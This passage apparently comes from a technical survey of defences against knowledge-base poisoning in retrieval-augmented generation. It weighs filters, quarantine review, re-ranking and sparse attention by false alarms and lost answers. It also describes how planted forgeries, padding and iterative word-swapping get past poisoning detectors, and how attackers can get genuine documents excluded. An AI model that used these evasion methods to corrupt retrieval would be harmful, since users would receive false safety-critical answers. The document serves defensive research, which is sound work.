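| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 1% |

The last column assumes ten legitimate documents per question and independent errors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, all ten get through with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of questions lose at least one. If the errors were concentrated on certain questions, fewer questions would be affected, but each would lose more documents. The table also holds the miss rate at 10% throughout, which is optimistic because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms normally lets more poisoned documents through.

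At a 5% false-positive rate, the filter flags 55.5 legitimate documents for every poisoned one. Under the cost rule, excluding everything it flags is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 55.5 times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion. At a 1% rate, the ratio has to be at least 11.1. Of the four illustrative ratios, only 20 would justify exclusion at the 1% rate, and none would at the 5% rate. It may still make sense to exclude the documents with the highest scores, since they are more likely to be poisoned than the average flagged document.

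A scorer calibrated on a typical test set can make the problem worse by overstating the probability that a document is poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated theirs on sets in which 34.3% of the documents were poisoned. If their scorer gave a document a 50% probability of being poisoned in a system where only 0.1% of documents are, adjusting for the lower base rate would reduce that to about 0.2%. With r at 10, the scorer would have to give a probability of 98% to justify excluding a document.

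This adjustment works only if the probabilities have no error other than the base rate. When Kumar and Sahaym tried it, the total cost of errors didn't change on the medical or financial collection and rose on the legal one.

### Referring doubtful documents to a person

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow added a third option, "reject", which means declining to classify an item. In RAG, this corresponds to referring a document to a reviewer, not to excluding it.

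Let a be the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrongful exclusion. If the reviewer always decides correctly, referral is the cheapest choice when

a/r < p < 1 − a

With r at 10 and a at 0.3, the filter should admit documents below 3%, refer those between 3% and 70%, and exclude those above 70%. Without referral, it would exclude everything from 9% upwards, so adding referral turns most of those exclusions into reviews. Referral is never the cheapest choice if a review costs more than r/(1 + r) times as much as a wrongful exclusion (0.91 times when r is 10).

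Referral can require many reviews. In the base-rate example with a 1% false-positive rate, the average flagged document has an 8.3% chance of being poisoned, which puts it in the referral range. If the filter referred every flagged document, someone would have to check 1,089 documents to find 90 poisoned ones. The loss assigned to a review should also include the delay to the answer and the reviewer's mistakes, both of which depend on how the organisation handles referrals.

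### A wrong threshold or a lost signal

A threshold that works when the operator sets it can fail when attackers change how they write. Kumar and Sahaym showed this with their own scorer on the medical collection. The planted texts were much shorter than the genuine abstracts, and the scorer caught all of them without a false alarm. They then padded the planted texts to a normal length without changing the attack, using three kinds of padding to separate the effect of length from that of content.

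| Padding | AUROC | Missed at the scorer's own threshold | Missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sentences | 0.880 | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| The same sentences with their words shuffled | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Invented words | 0.999 | 96.8% | 0% |

With shuffled words, the search still retrieved 96% of the planted texts and 94% reached the model. Readers could not tell this from the AUROC of 0.953, because RAGuard had the same AUROC on the original Natural Questions attack, where it missed only 19% of the planted passages. With invented words, the scorer ranked the documents almost perfectly but still missed nearly all the poisoned ones.

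The scorer had learned that short documents were likely to be poisoned, so it gave documents of normal length lower scores. Suppose legitimate documents score about 0.001, planted ones score 0.99 and the threshold for exclusion is 0.09. If padding the planted documents lowers their scores to 0.02, they still rank above the legitimate ones, but none reaches the threshold.

An operator can correct this by lowering the threshold, but that will also exclude more legitimate documents. Kumar and Sahaym set a new threshold from a percentile of clean scores and tested it on the texts padded with genuine sentences. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, while the false-positive rate rose by 1.47 percentage points. If the same rates held in the base-rate example, the new threshold would catch 23 more poisoned documents and exclude about 1,470 more legitimate ones, or roughly 63 for each additional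 poisoned document caught.

Changing the scorer worked better than changing the threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym stopped giving their scorer document length, it missed 20% of the texts padded with genuine sentences and 3% of those padded with shuffled words. A different type of model, given the original information including length, missed none. The failure was therefore partly specific to their scorer, as they acknowledge. But padding also affected TrustRAG's first stage, which missed none of the planted texts without padding and 83% of those padded with shuffled words.

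No threshold can separate poisoned documents from legitimate ones when their scores are nearly the same. When Kumar and Sahaym both padded the medical texts and removed the target question from them, the AUROC fell to 0.503. Catching half of the poisoned documents would then have meant excluding about half of the legitimate ones. Setting a new threshold from clean scores reduced the miss rate by less than three percentage points. The search retrieved few of these texts, but it retrieved most of the one-fact forgeries on Natural Questions, and the score was almost as poor at distinguishing those from legitimate documents.

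A filter can also lose only part of its signal, as RAGuard did when the planted passages no longer contained the target question. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, its miss rate rose from 22% to 80%.

To tell which problem they have, operators need to compare the ranking with the decisions on examples of the new attack. They can't tell from the false-positive rate, which stayed at zero in the padding tests while the scorer missed nearly everything. To an operator, that would look the same as a period without attacks.

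An attacker who can test documents against the system doesn't need to know the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym simulated one who learned only whether each document had reached the model's context. The attacker started with forgeries that resembled genuine passages and swapped words, making up to 500 attempts per document. The scorer missed 3% of the unmodified texts but 97.7% of the final versions, and the retriever still returned 87% of them. If the operator lowered the threshold in response, the attacker could repeat the process.

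## What answers lose when documents are excluded

A false-positive rate measures the share of legitimate documents that a filter excludes, but users see only the answer. Excluding one of these documents may leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong, depending mostly on what the remaining documents contain.

### What the engineer would be told

An answer can suffer in at least five ways:

- It turns from right to wrong because the model no longer has the passage that supported it.
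- The system refuses to answer.
- The context is empty, and the model answers from its training alone.
- The answer is still right but rests on less evidence, so the reader doesn't hear about an exception or a disagreement.
- A correction is missing, and the answer repeats what used to be true.

These overlap. A missing correction usually makes the answer wrong too, but the error is harder to spot because the remaining documents support it.

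In the valve example, the loss depends on which of the ten passages the filter excludes:

| Excluded | What the model reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One manual | Seven manuals (40 bar), the bulletin (30), the planted page (60) | Nothing lost |
| The planted page | Eight manuals, the bulletin | Nothing lost |
| The bulletin | Eight manuals, the planted page | Correction missing; 40 or 60, both wrong |
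| The bulletin and the planted page | Eight manuals | Correction missing; 40, with no sign of disagreement |
| All eight manuals | The bulletin, the planted page | Less evidence; 30, 60 or a refusal |
| All ten | Nothing | A refusal, or an answer from training, probably 40 |

A refusal is probably the least dangerous of the bad results, because the engineer knows to look up the figure elsewhere. If the assistant tells her the figure is 40 bar and cites several manuals, she has no reason to check.

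Even a perfect filter, shown in the second row, doesn't guarantee the right answer. The model has to follow one bulletin over eight manuals, and if it follows the majority, it will output 40. It might also have output 40 with no filter, in which case excluding the bulletin takes away the engineer's chance of a right answer but doesn't change the answer she gets. To measure what filtering loses, researchers have to compare answers to the same questions with and without the filter.

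### When other documents hold the same fact

Excluding a document does little harm if the remaining documents contain the same information. Jin and colleagues use this argument to defend CleanBase, which wrongly flagged about 2% of genuine documents on average across six collections. Even a low rate can affect many documents. On HotpotQA, CleanBase wrongly flagged 4.0% of genuine documents, or about 209,000.

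If a filter made its mistakes independently, it would rarely remove every copy of a fact that appears in several documents. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a fact in one document would have a 5% chance of being lost. That chance would fall to 0.25% for a fact in two documents and 0.0125% for a fact in three.

But CleanBase flags similar documents in groups, so its mistakes aren't independent. If the eight manuals formed a clique, it would remove all of them, leaving none as a backup. The bulletin would probably survive, because it has no close copies.

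Outlier filters tend to make the opposite mistake. RAGSentinel and the attention-variance filter exclude passages that differ from the others, and the facts in those passages are the least likely to appear elsewhere. The redundancy argument therefore applies better to CleanBase than to an outlier filter, provided that documents outside the flagged group contain the same information.

Even with CleanBase, documents with similar wording can contain different facts. A manufacturer might issue three bulletins from one template, each lowering the limit for a different valve. Their embeddings could be close enough to form a clique, even though each bulletin contains a number found nowhere else.

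Jin and colleagues tested the argument in two ways. They first asked up to 500 ordinary questions per collection, with no planted documents. CleanBase barely changed the average share of relevant documents that the search returned, which went from 53.9% to 53.6%. But Jin and colleagues note that those questions may not have depended on the documents CleanBase removed.

They therefore sampled documents that CleanBase or either of two other detectors had wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question from each. The table shows how often the system still retrieved the source document and how closely its answers resembled a reference answer, averaged over the six collections. PromptGuard, which detects injected instructions, wrongly flagged 28% of genuine documents on average.

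| Defence | Source document retrieved | Similarity to reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 83.4 |
| CleanBase | 85.0% | 82.8 |
| TrustRAG | 64.1% | 74.8 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 73.8 |

CleanBase's average fall in similarity is small, but the average includes many questions it couldn't have affected. On HotpotQA, PromptGuard wrongly flagged 57.5% of the documents, so CleanBase had kept most of the sampled documents. Across all the collections, CleanBase removed the source for roughly 9% of the questions. If those questions account for the whole fall in similarity, their scores fell by about 7 points on average. The same calculation for PromptGuard gives a fall of 11 to 12 points.

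The similarity score is also a poor measure of whether an answer is right. It is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's answer and the reference answer. A sentence giving the limit as 40 bar would probably score almost as well as one giving it as 30 bar. With PromptGuard, the system lost the source for most of the questions and still scored 73.8. Perhaps other documents supplied the answers, or perhaps the score barely drops when an answer is wrong. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is weaker support for the redundancy argument than it appears.

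The retrieval column is easier to interpret, and its results are poor for TrustRAG. With no attack on the system, TrustRAG let the source document through for only 32% of the questions on HotpotQA and FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, compared with at least 96% without a defence.

### Errors prevented and errors introduced

A defence can keep the model from giving the attacker's answer to one question and cause it to give the attacker's answer to another. Dahal and Xiong designed their evaluation to count both effects. For each question, they collect answers from clean and poisoned retrieval, with the defence off and on, which gives four answers. The question, the attacker's answer and the answering model are the same across all four.

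Under poisoned retrieval, the number of answers containing the attacker's wording then changes as follows:

number without the defence − number with it = prevented − introduced

A report that counts only the attacks a defence stopped leaves out the last term. Here are the counts for TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions:

| Planted passages per question | Without TrustRAG | Prevented | Introduced | With TrustRAG |
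|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Five | 96 | 65 | 1 | 32 |

With one planted passage, TrustRAG appeared to have no net effect, because string matching showed it preventing the false claim in 20 answers and introducing it in another 20. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of changed answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. The other 14 introductions were counted because the defended answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

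TrustRAG did more good than harm on these questions, but on six of them the system gave a false answer that it hadn't given without the defence. Dahal and Xiong don't trace the cause. TrustRAG's first stage tends to let a planted passage through when there is only one, and it may have done so here while removing genuine passages, leaving the model with less evidence against the planted one.

The review probably understates TrustRAG's benefit, because it covered only the answers in which the attacker's wording had appeared or disappeared. Another 40 answers contained the wording both with and without TrustRAG, and some of those may have changed from endorsing the claim to rejecting it. A judge model that scored every answer counted 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

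TrustRAG also changed the answers when no passage was planted. The attacker's wording appeared in 17 of the 100 clean HotpotQA answers without the defence and in 29 with it. This can make the defence look better than it is when the attack's effect is measured by how much planting a passage raises the count. That increase was 43 without TrustRAG (from 17 to 60) and 31 with it (from 29 to 60). The apparent reduction of 12 comes entirely from the clean answers, since the count after planting was 60 in both cases.

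The extra matches are not necessarily errors. TrustRAG writes long explanations, with a median of about 170 words in one set of clean questions, and a long answer has more room to mention a wrong candidate. The length also makes correctness hard to score. Dahal and Xiong had the judge assess answers to 200 more clean questions from each benchmark, and it was uncertain about 147 of TrustRAG's answers on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions.

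The judge marked 87 of the 200 HotpotQA answers correct without a defence. With TrustRAG, it marked 20 of those as still correct and 5 as wrong, and gave no definite verdict on the other 62. TrustRAG may therefore have spoiled anywhere from 5 to 67 of the 87 correct answers. Even the definite verdicts are doubtful, because in a separate audit the judge agreed with human reviewers on 50 of the 68 answers it marked as correct or wrong. Dahal and Xiong conclude that the effect on clean answers is unresolved, which seems right to me.

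These results all apply to their adaptation of TrustRAG, which they say is not an exact reproduction. It also did badly against passages they wrote to mislead only when combined with genuine ones. It stopped 10 of the 27 successful attacks but introduced 20 new matches, for a total of 37. These counts again come from string matching, so some of the 20 may be responses that contain the matched string but reject it.

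### Measured costs in accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues measured clean accuracy directly and report that it fell by an average of 4% to 6% with the attention-variance filter, which had an average false-positive rate of 0.24.

The 24% false-positive rate that Choudhary and colleagues report is the share of clean candidate sets from which the filter removes anything. At their default setting, the filter can remove only one of the ten passages in a set, so it removes about 2.4% of genuine passages. That is quite a low false-positive rate by the definition used elsewhere in the field.

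Accuracy seems to drop a lot when so few documents are removed. Choudhary and colleagues report the drop and the number of documents removed for two models on three sets of 100 questions. The RealtimeQA questions are about recent news.

| Model | Questions | Sets that lost a passage | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 11% | 81% | 76% |
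| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 26% | 72% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 36% | 62% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 9% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA | 24% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 36% | 59% | 54% |

Over the six rows, the filter removed a passage 142 times and the number of correct answers fell by 31. If the removals caused the whole drop, about one correct answer was lost for every five removals. The filter also rearranges the passages, which may have caused some of the drop.

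Choudhary and colleagues argue that dropping a few genuine passages from a mostly genuine set rarely affects the output. That would be plausible if the filter removed passages at random, but it removes the one the model gave the most attention, which is often likely to contain the answer. They acknowledge this risk for questions that very few genuine passages answer.

The loss of accuracy also varies with the settings. When the passages came from Wikipedia instead of Google Search, Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 59% to 43% if the filter counted only the five most heavily weighted tokens in each passage. It stayed at 59% if the filter counted every token, as it did for the table above.

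RAGSentinel excludes far more, because it never passes on more than half of the candidate set. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark that Quan and colleagues tested with nothing planted, clean accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points. The average conceals a wide range:

| Answering model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71% → 69% | 73% → 68% | 82% → 82% |
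| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% → 71% | 76% → 61% | 86% → 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% → 63% | 71% → 69% | 77% → 74% |

With half of the passages missing, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MS MARCO was unchanged, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 14 points. RAGSentinel chooses passages without using the answering model, so it should have discarded much the same ones for both. Quan and colleagues cite the Mistral-7B figure as confirmation that the filter doesn't aggressively discard genuine documents, but Mistral-7B was less affected by the missing passages than Llama-3.1-8B was. An operator who changes the answering model would need to measure the loss of accuracy again.

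The false-positive rate that Quan and colleagues report doesn't capture this loss either. They count a genuine passage as wrongly flagged only if it lies outside the adapted radius. The cap then removes some passages inside the radius, but they still count those as correctly passed. They attribute the small accuracy loss to the low false-positive rate, even though the filter withheld at least half of the genuine passages for every clean question.

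HotpotQA questions typically need facts from two documents, so a filter that drops one of them can leave the model unable to answer. It is unclear whether this explains Llama-3.1-8B's 15-point fall, since Qwen-2.5-7B lost only two points on the same benchmark.

Accuracy figures also leave out some of the harm. A test that checks for one short answer doesn't detect that a response omitted an exception, and an average doesn't show which users get worse answers. Quan and colleagues warn that the risk may be greater for speakers of languages with little training data, whose questions may produce less orderly patterns in the surrogate model.

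TrustRAG discards many genuine passages, yet in the same comparison its clean accuracy was on average less than 2 points below that of the undefended system, and on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B it was 5 points higher. This is probably because its second stage uses information the model learned in training. Many benchmark questions concern settled facts that the model has already learned, so it can answer them without the passage. A company's valve bulletin is unlikely to have been in the training data, so accuracy on trivia is a poor guide to how much worse answers get when such a document is excluded.

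### When nothing is left to read

When every retrieved document is excluded, the model can answer only from its own knowledge. TrustRAG's first stage left the context empty for 84 of 100 questions in Kumar and Sahaym's five-passage test. Nearly all the retrieved text in that test was poisoned, so an empty context may well be better than five forged passages.

If the filter removes the documents that contain the answer, the model's response depends on instructions unrelated to the filter. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues prompt the model to say it doesn't know the answer if the retrieved text doesn't contain it, so a model that follows this instruction will decline to answer.

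As Choudhary and colleagues describe it, one version of the RobustRAG defence gets a separate answer from each passage and keeps only the keywords that recur. If no passage yields a keyword, the system discards all the passages and asks the model to answer without them. They found this happens with HotpotQA, where no single passage is enough to answer the question, so every separate answer is "I don't know".

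If the model answers the valve question from memory, the engineer might not be able to tell that it had read no documents, unless the system displays a notice or leaves out its usual citations.

RAGSentinel always keeps the nearest half of the passages, so it can't produce an empty context. But if all ten passages were planted, it would still pass five of them to the model.

### Building regulations and an amendment that stayed readable

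The studies so far mostly use general-knowledge questions. Yingyan He's master's thesis (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, covers a subject much closer to the valve problem. Its corpus was the UK government's Approved Documents, which give figures, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, that amendments occasionally change. He wrote 150 questions and registered the hypotheses before running the first attack.

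The system was LightRAG, which retrieves passages in the usual way and also uses a knowledge graph. When a document enters the collection, LightRAG extracts the things it mentions and the relationships between them, and stores a short description of each. The model can read both the passages and the descriptions.

With no defence, planting five passages per question made the system return the attacker's value on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). The study then tested three layers of defence in every combination. One layer checks the finished answer with a natural language inference model, which judges whether a cited passage supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The system withholds any answer that this check can't confirm.

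Every combination that included this check met the registered threshold for stopping attacks by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The text attack alone had succeeded on only 22%, so most of the refused questions were probably ones whose answers it hadn't changed. In the main experiments, the check never found a contradiction and only reported that it couldn't confirm the answer. It also led to refusals on the clean collection, where accuracy fell by up to 74 percentage points.

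An attack success rate near zero therefore has two different explanations, and He recommends reporting the refusal rate and the clean accuracy alongside it. Users can at least see a refusal. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points on the questions the system answered but reduced the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points, so users couldn't have detected the errors from the tone.

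Another layer filters documents by provenance, or where they came from, and withholds every passage whose document isn't on an approved list, regardless of the passage's content. This caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy, although the margin was only 0.36 points and a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points. The official documents had been registered on the list beforehand, so the filter should have had little or nothing legitimate to exclude.

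The harder case is a genuine document that nobody has registered yet, such as a new amendment. In a second set of experiments, he left a legitimate amendment off the list and asked 20 questions that depended on it. He again found no measurable loss of accuracy.

The system hadn't actually excluded the amendment. The filter withheld its passages, but LightRAG had already copied its wording into the graph's descriptions, which don't record the document they came from. That wording reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions He could check. The experiment therefore doesn't show that excluding the amendment is harmless, and it gives no estimate of how much worse answers get when a correction is missing.

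It does show that quarantine can fail without anyone noticing. Poisoned text reached the model by the same route, and none of the three layers inspected it. In the valve example, an operator could quarantine the forged page while a graph entry made from it kept supplying the 60 bar figure. Stored summaries or saved answers could cause the same problem, so a system that quarantines a document must also withhold anything derived from that document.

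A model that reads an amendment may still not use it properly. The benchmark had two questions about which official document governs a particular value, and the system failed to name the right document for either. Two questions are very few, and the thesis covers only one system, one answering model and one country's regulations. But the valve assistant also has to determine which document governs when it reads one bulletin and eight manuals.

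### Getting honest documents excluded

An attacker can sometimes succeed by getting a document excluded, without making the system repeat a falsehood. Someone who doesn't want anyone to read a safety bulletin gains just as much if a filter removes it. If the filter compares documents with one another, outsiders have some influence over what it removes.

RAGSentinel, for example, is likely to exclude the genuine passages if planted ones outnumber them. Planted documents may also cause CleanBase to flag genuine ones. Its false-positive rate on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, ranged from 0.0% to 1.0% depending on which attack Jin and colleagues used. The genuine documents were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the planted ones. The attacks were designed to change answers, so any effect on genuine documents was a side effect.

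If a system refuses to answer whenever the retrieved passages look suspicious, an attacker who wants to prevent an answer doesn't have to avoid detection. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, every attack that the score-gap detector caught ended in no answer instead of a false one. That is usually an improvement, but the engineer would still not learn that the limit is 30 bar, and the outcome would count as a success for the defence when calculating the attack success rate.

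## Review, release and ways to limit a document without excluding it

If a filter withholds the valve bulletin, the engineer gets the right limit only after someone notices the mistake and restores the bulletin, so the value of quarantine depends on the review that follows it. A designer can instead leave a suspect document in the context and reduce its effect on the answer. This avoids the wait, but it also keeps forged documents in the context.

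### From flag to release

CISA's quarantine procedure is a good starting point, but CISA wrote it for ordinary files, so the adaptations suggested here are inferences from how RAG filters work.

The quarantine log should record the question, the other passages, the threshold and the filter version along with the score. RAGSentinel's distance for the bulletin depends on the other nine passages, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from "1.68" alone. The system should also store the exact text it flagged, because the original page may change before the review. It also has to find anything made from that text, such as the graph descriptions in He's building-regulations study.

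A reviewer is useful only if she has evidence that the filter lacked. For the bulletin, she needs to find out who uploaded it, when it arrived, and whether the manufacturer confirms the new limit. She should take the manufacturer's phone number from an older manual, since an attacker could have put a false one in the bulletin. A date in the text proves little, because some attacks add dates to make a document look current. The upload record is harder to fake. A second document that gives the same limit helps only if it came from a different source.

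The review also needs a deadline, but it isn't safe to release or delete documents automatically when the deadline passes. If unreviewed documents return to the corpus, an attacker can simply wait, or delay the review by flooding the queue with odd but harmless documents. If the system deletes them, legitimate documents such as the bulletin are lost. It is better to give the decision to a named person who can weigh both risks. The order of the queue also matters, since a filter may send reviewers over a thousand documents to find 90 planted ones. A document that contradicts several others about a safety limit should be reviewed before a duplicate press release.

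Meanwhile, the assistant can tell the engineer that a recent document about this valve is under review. She still doesn't learn the limit, but she has a reason to phone someone before relying on 40 bar.

When a reviewer releases a document, the system should record the decision as well as restore the file, or the next question about the valve will trigger the same flag. The record should apply only to the exact text reviewed, so that the approval doesn't carry over to an altered copy. If the manufacturer confirms the change, the reviewer also learns that eight manuals are out of date. Marking them as superseded may improve the next answer more than releasing the bulletin, because otherwise the model still receives eight passages that contradict the one from the bulletin.

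### Separate answers from separate passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which keeps every passage but divides them into groups. The model answers from each group separately, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. If each of ten passages forms its own group, one planted passage can affect only one of the ten answers.

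The keyword version extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, ignoring repeats within an answer, and discards those with low counts. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without rereading the passages. Suppose seven of ten answers contain "Everest" and the system keeps keywords with a count of three or more. An attacker who replaces one passage can cut the count for "Everest" to six and give a false name a count of one, so the system keeps "Everest" and discards the false name, whatever the planted passage contains.

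Another version combines probabilities instead of keywords. The model predicts each token of the answer separately from each group, and the system adds up the probabilities. No probability can exceed one, so a single group has limited influence on the total.

These limits hold for any text an attacker could write, which lets Xiang and colleagues prove a minimum level of accuracy without testing attacks. On the RealtimeQA news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with nothing planted. Its certified accuracy was 38%, meaning that the answers to 38% of the questions are guaranteed to stay right even if the attacker knows the whole system. An ordinary RAG system scored 69% and had no guarantee. Against actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

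Most of that evaluation used one planted passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that the task makes sense only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone. They also don't rely on timestamps, because attackers can fake them.

Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted keyword version with one and then five planted passages per question, retrieving five passages each time. The table shows how many of 100 answers the judge model classified as endorsing the attacker's claim.

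| Benchmark | Planted per question | No defence | Keyword version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | One | 35 | 34 |
| HotpotQA | Five | 77 | 58 |
| Natural Questions | One | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions | Five | 59 | 47 |

Answering from each passage separately and then combining the answers halved endorsements in one setting and had no effect in another. On HotpotQA, a single genuine passage often can't supply an answer, but a planted one usually can. When Dahal and Xiong gave the model only one planted passage, it reproduced the attacker's wording in 57 of the 60 successful HotpotQA cases. Separating the passages may therefore leave the planted one as the only source of a definite answer. With five planted passages, the HotpotQA context contained no genuine ones, so combining answers couldn't have recovered the correct answer.

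Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object to answering from each passage separately because this assumes that each good document is enough to answer the question. They also object to the number of answers the model must generate. Ten passages require ten answers plus a final one. Pairing the passages reduces the total to six, but a planted passage can then spoil the answer it shares with a good one.

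### Moving suspect documents down the list

A re-ranker reorders the retrieved documents without changing their text. In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) base the new order on how stable each passage's match with the question is. They reason that a passage an attacker has optimised for the search may owe its high score to a few fragile features.

ProGRank tests for this by disturbing the match several times, for example by hiding random words in the passage. Each time, it calculates how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's internal parameters. This gives one gradient, *g*, per run. A measure of agreement compares the gradients:

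agreement = length of the average *g* ÷ √(average squared length of *g*)

Identical gradients give 1. Two gradients of equal length at right angles give 0.71. The passage's penalty is the negative logarithm of its agreement, so it is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. A second penalty responds to how far the gradients stray from their average. The new score is

similarity − weight × (agreement penalty + dispersion penalty)

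With a weight of one half, the agreement penalty alone would lower a planted passage's score from 0.80 to about 0.63. A genuine passage with a stable score of 0.75 would then rank above it.

The weight is meant to concentrate the penalties on passages near the top of the list. It is an S-shaped function of the passage's similarity minus a cut-off. But cosine similarities differ by fairly small amounts, and the published function gives every passage within 0.3 of the cut-off a weight between 0.43 and 0.57. It therefore penalises lower-ranked passages almost as heavily as higher-ranked ones.

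ProGRank reduced the number of planted passages near the top of the results on every benchmark tested, but on Natural Questions and MS MARCO the rate at which they reached the top 50 was still around 30%. Yin and colleagues say they don't expect every planted passage to be unstable. A fluent forgery that copies the bulletin and changes one number should be about as stable as the original.

Each penalty depends only on the question and one passage, so an attacker can't avoid it by planting four more passages alongside the first. The method needs no extra answers from the language model, but it has to run the retriever repeatedly for each candidate. As with any down-ranking, the planted passage stays in the context if the model reads all ten passages.

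RAGMask, one of the two methods from Pathmanathan and colleagues, also re-ranks. It hides each segment of a document in turn and removes any segment whose absence sharply reduces the document's similarity to the question. That segment may be text an attacker added so that the search would retrieve the document or, in the bulletin, the sentence that names the valve.

### Stopping passages from affecting one another

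Language models normally process a prompt from left to right, and as they read each passage, their attention can draw on the passages before it. A forged passage early in the prompt can therefore alter the model's internal representation of a genuine passage that follows. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, prevent this by stopping the tokens in each passage from attending to any other passage. The question and the answer can still attend to every passage, so the model can combine facts from several of them.

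Dekel and colleagues tested whether the interference is real. They took the representation of a genuine passage formed in the presence of a planted one, then measured how likely the model was to begin the right answer using that passage alone. The average probability was 4.9% with ordinary attention and 6.0% with their sparse attention. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the effect on finished answers was much larger. The table gives attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first with ordinary attention and then with sparse attention. TriviaQA is another set of general-knowledge questions.

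| Planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 36% → 10% | 66% → 28% | 41% → 11% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% → 17% | 68% → 41% | 47% → 20% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% → 43% | 82% → 67% | 66% → 49% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% → 39% | 77% → 63% | 62% → 46% |

The benefit shrinks quickly as the share of planted passages grows. Dekel and colleagues left out the case of three planted passages among five because they didn't expect the model to answer correctly from a mostly false context. Stopping an attack also didn't always produce the right answer. With one planted passage among five on Natural Questions, attack success fell by 24 percentage points but accuracy rose by only four.

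They also tested five candidate forgeries for each question, planting either the one closest to the genuine passages or the one furthest away. With sparse attention on Natural Questions, the closest succeeded 23% of the time and the furthest 15%. With ordinary attention, the gap was smaller (42% and 39%). If that pattern holds generally, the forgeries that an outlier filter is most likely to miss also succeed somewhat more often than the ones it catches.

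Sparse attention lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On HotpotQA questions with only the relevant genuine documents supplied, accuracy fell from 78% to 71% for Llama, and by three and six points for two other models. Brief extra training on 1,000 HotpotQA examples more than made up the loss, raising Llama to 92%. But the models with ordinary attention didn't get the same training, so part of that gain may come from practice on the benchmark. The operator also has to control the model's attention, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

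Limiting documents and excluding them can work together. When three of ten HotpotQA passages were planted, the attack success rate was 38% with the RAGDefender filter alone and 26% with sparse attention added.

### Adding the missing side and searching in two ways

Yang and colleagues counter stance poisoning by combining their quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral with an instruction to the model to avoid bias. A small classifier labels 20 candidates to fill the quota. The full method brought the average stance closer to neutral in all eight combinations of direction and amount of planted material. The improvement was statistically clear in six of them, where planted documents made up between 11.9% and 18.9% of the debate material. Planted documents were not a majority in any of these tests. Labelling took about 1.5% as long as writing an answer on a graphics processor,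 or 16% on an ordinary processor.

A quota can select only from what the search has found. If the corpus contains nothing on one side, that side's place stays empty or goes to another document. Giving each side equal places also suits a debate better than a question of fact. In the example of nine drug trials that agree and one that doesn't, a quota of two documents per side would leave out most of the evidence for the likely answer.

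A system could adapt the idea to factual questions by running a second search whenever passages conflict. For the valve, it might search for revisions to the pressure limit. It could find a notice from another supplier that confirms the bulletin, but it could also find a second forgery.

Changing the search itself can keep some planted documents from being retrieved at all. Thornton combined similarity of embeddings with BM25, a standard measure of matching words that gives rarer words more weight. After scaling both to run from 0 to 1 for each question, the combined score is

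α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

With α at 0.5, a planted document that scores 0.95 on embeddings and 0.10 on keywords gets a combined score of 0.53. A genuine document that scores 0.70 and 0.80 gets 0.75 and ranks higher.

In Thornton's main test, this search never retrieved both planted documents, although one of the pair could still have reached the model. When the attacker optimised the documents for both scores, the search retrieved both in 20% to 44% of attacks, depending on α. Thornton ran that test 25 times per setting on a sample of 2,000 documents.

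On Wikipedia, the combined search retrieved both planted documents every time. Thornton still reports an attack success rate of zero there, because an attack counts as successful only if the documents also stay out of the results for harmless questions, and they didn't. That rate doesn't rule out users receiving the attacker's answer.

Each attack in these tests planted only two documents and the search returned five, so the attacker never had a majority of the results. The combined search is also a weak defence against the usual PoisonedRAG texts, which open with the target question and so should score well on keywords as well as embeddings.

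### Whether a warned model still follows the passage

The main objection to all these methods except exclusion is that they can leave the forgery where the model may use it and treat it as true, even after a warning.

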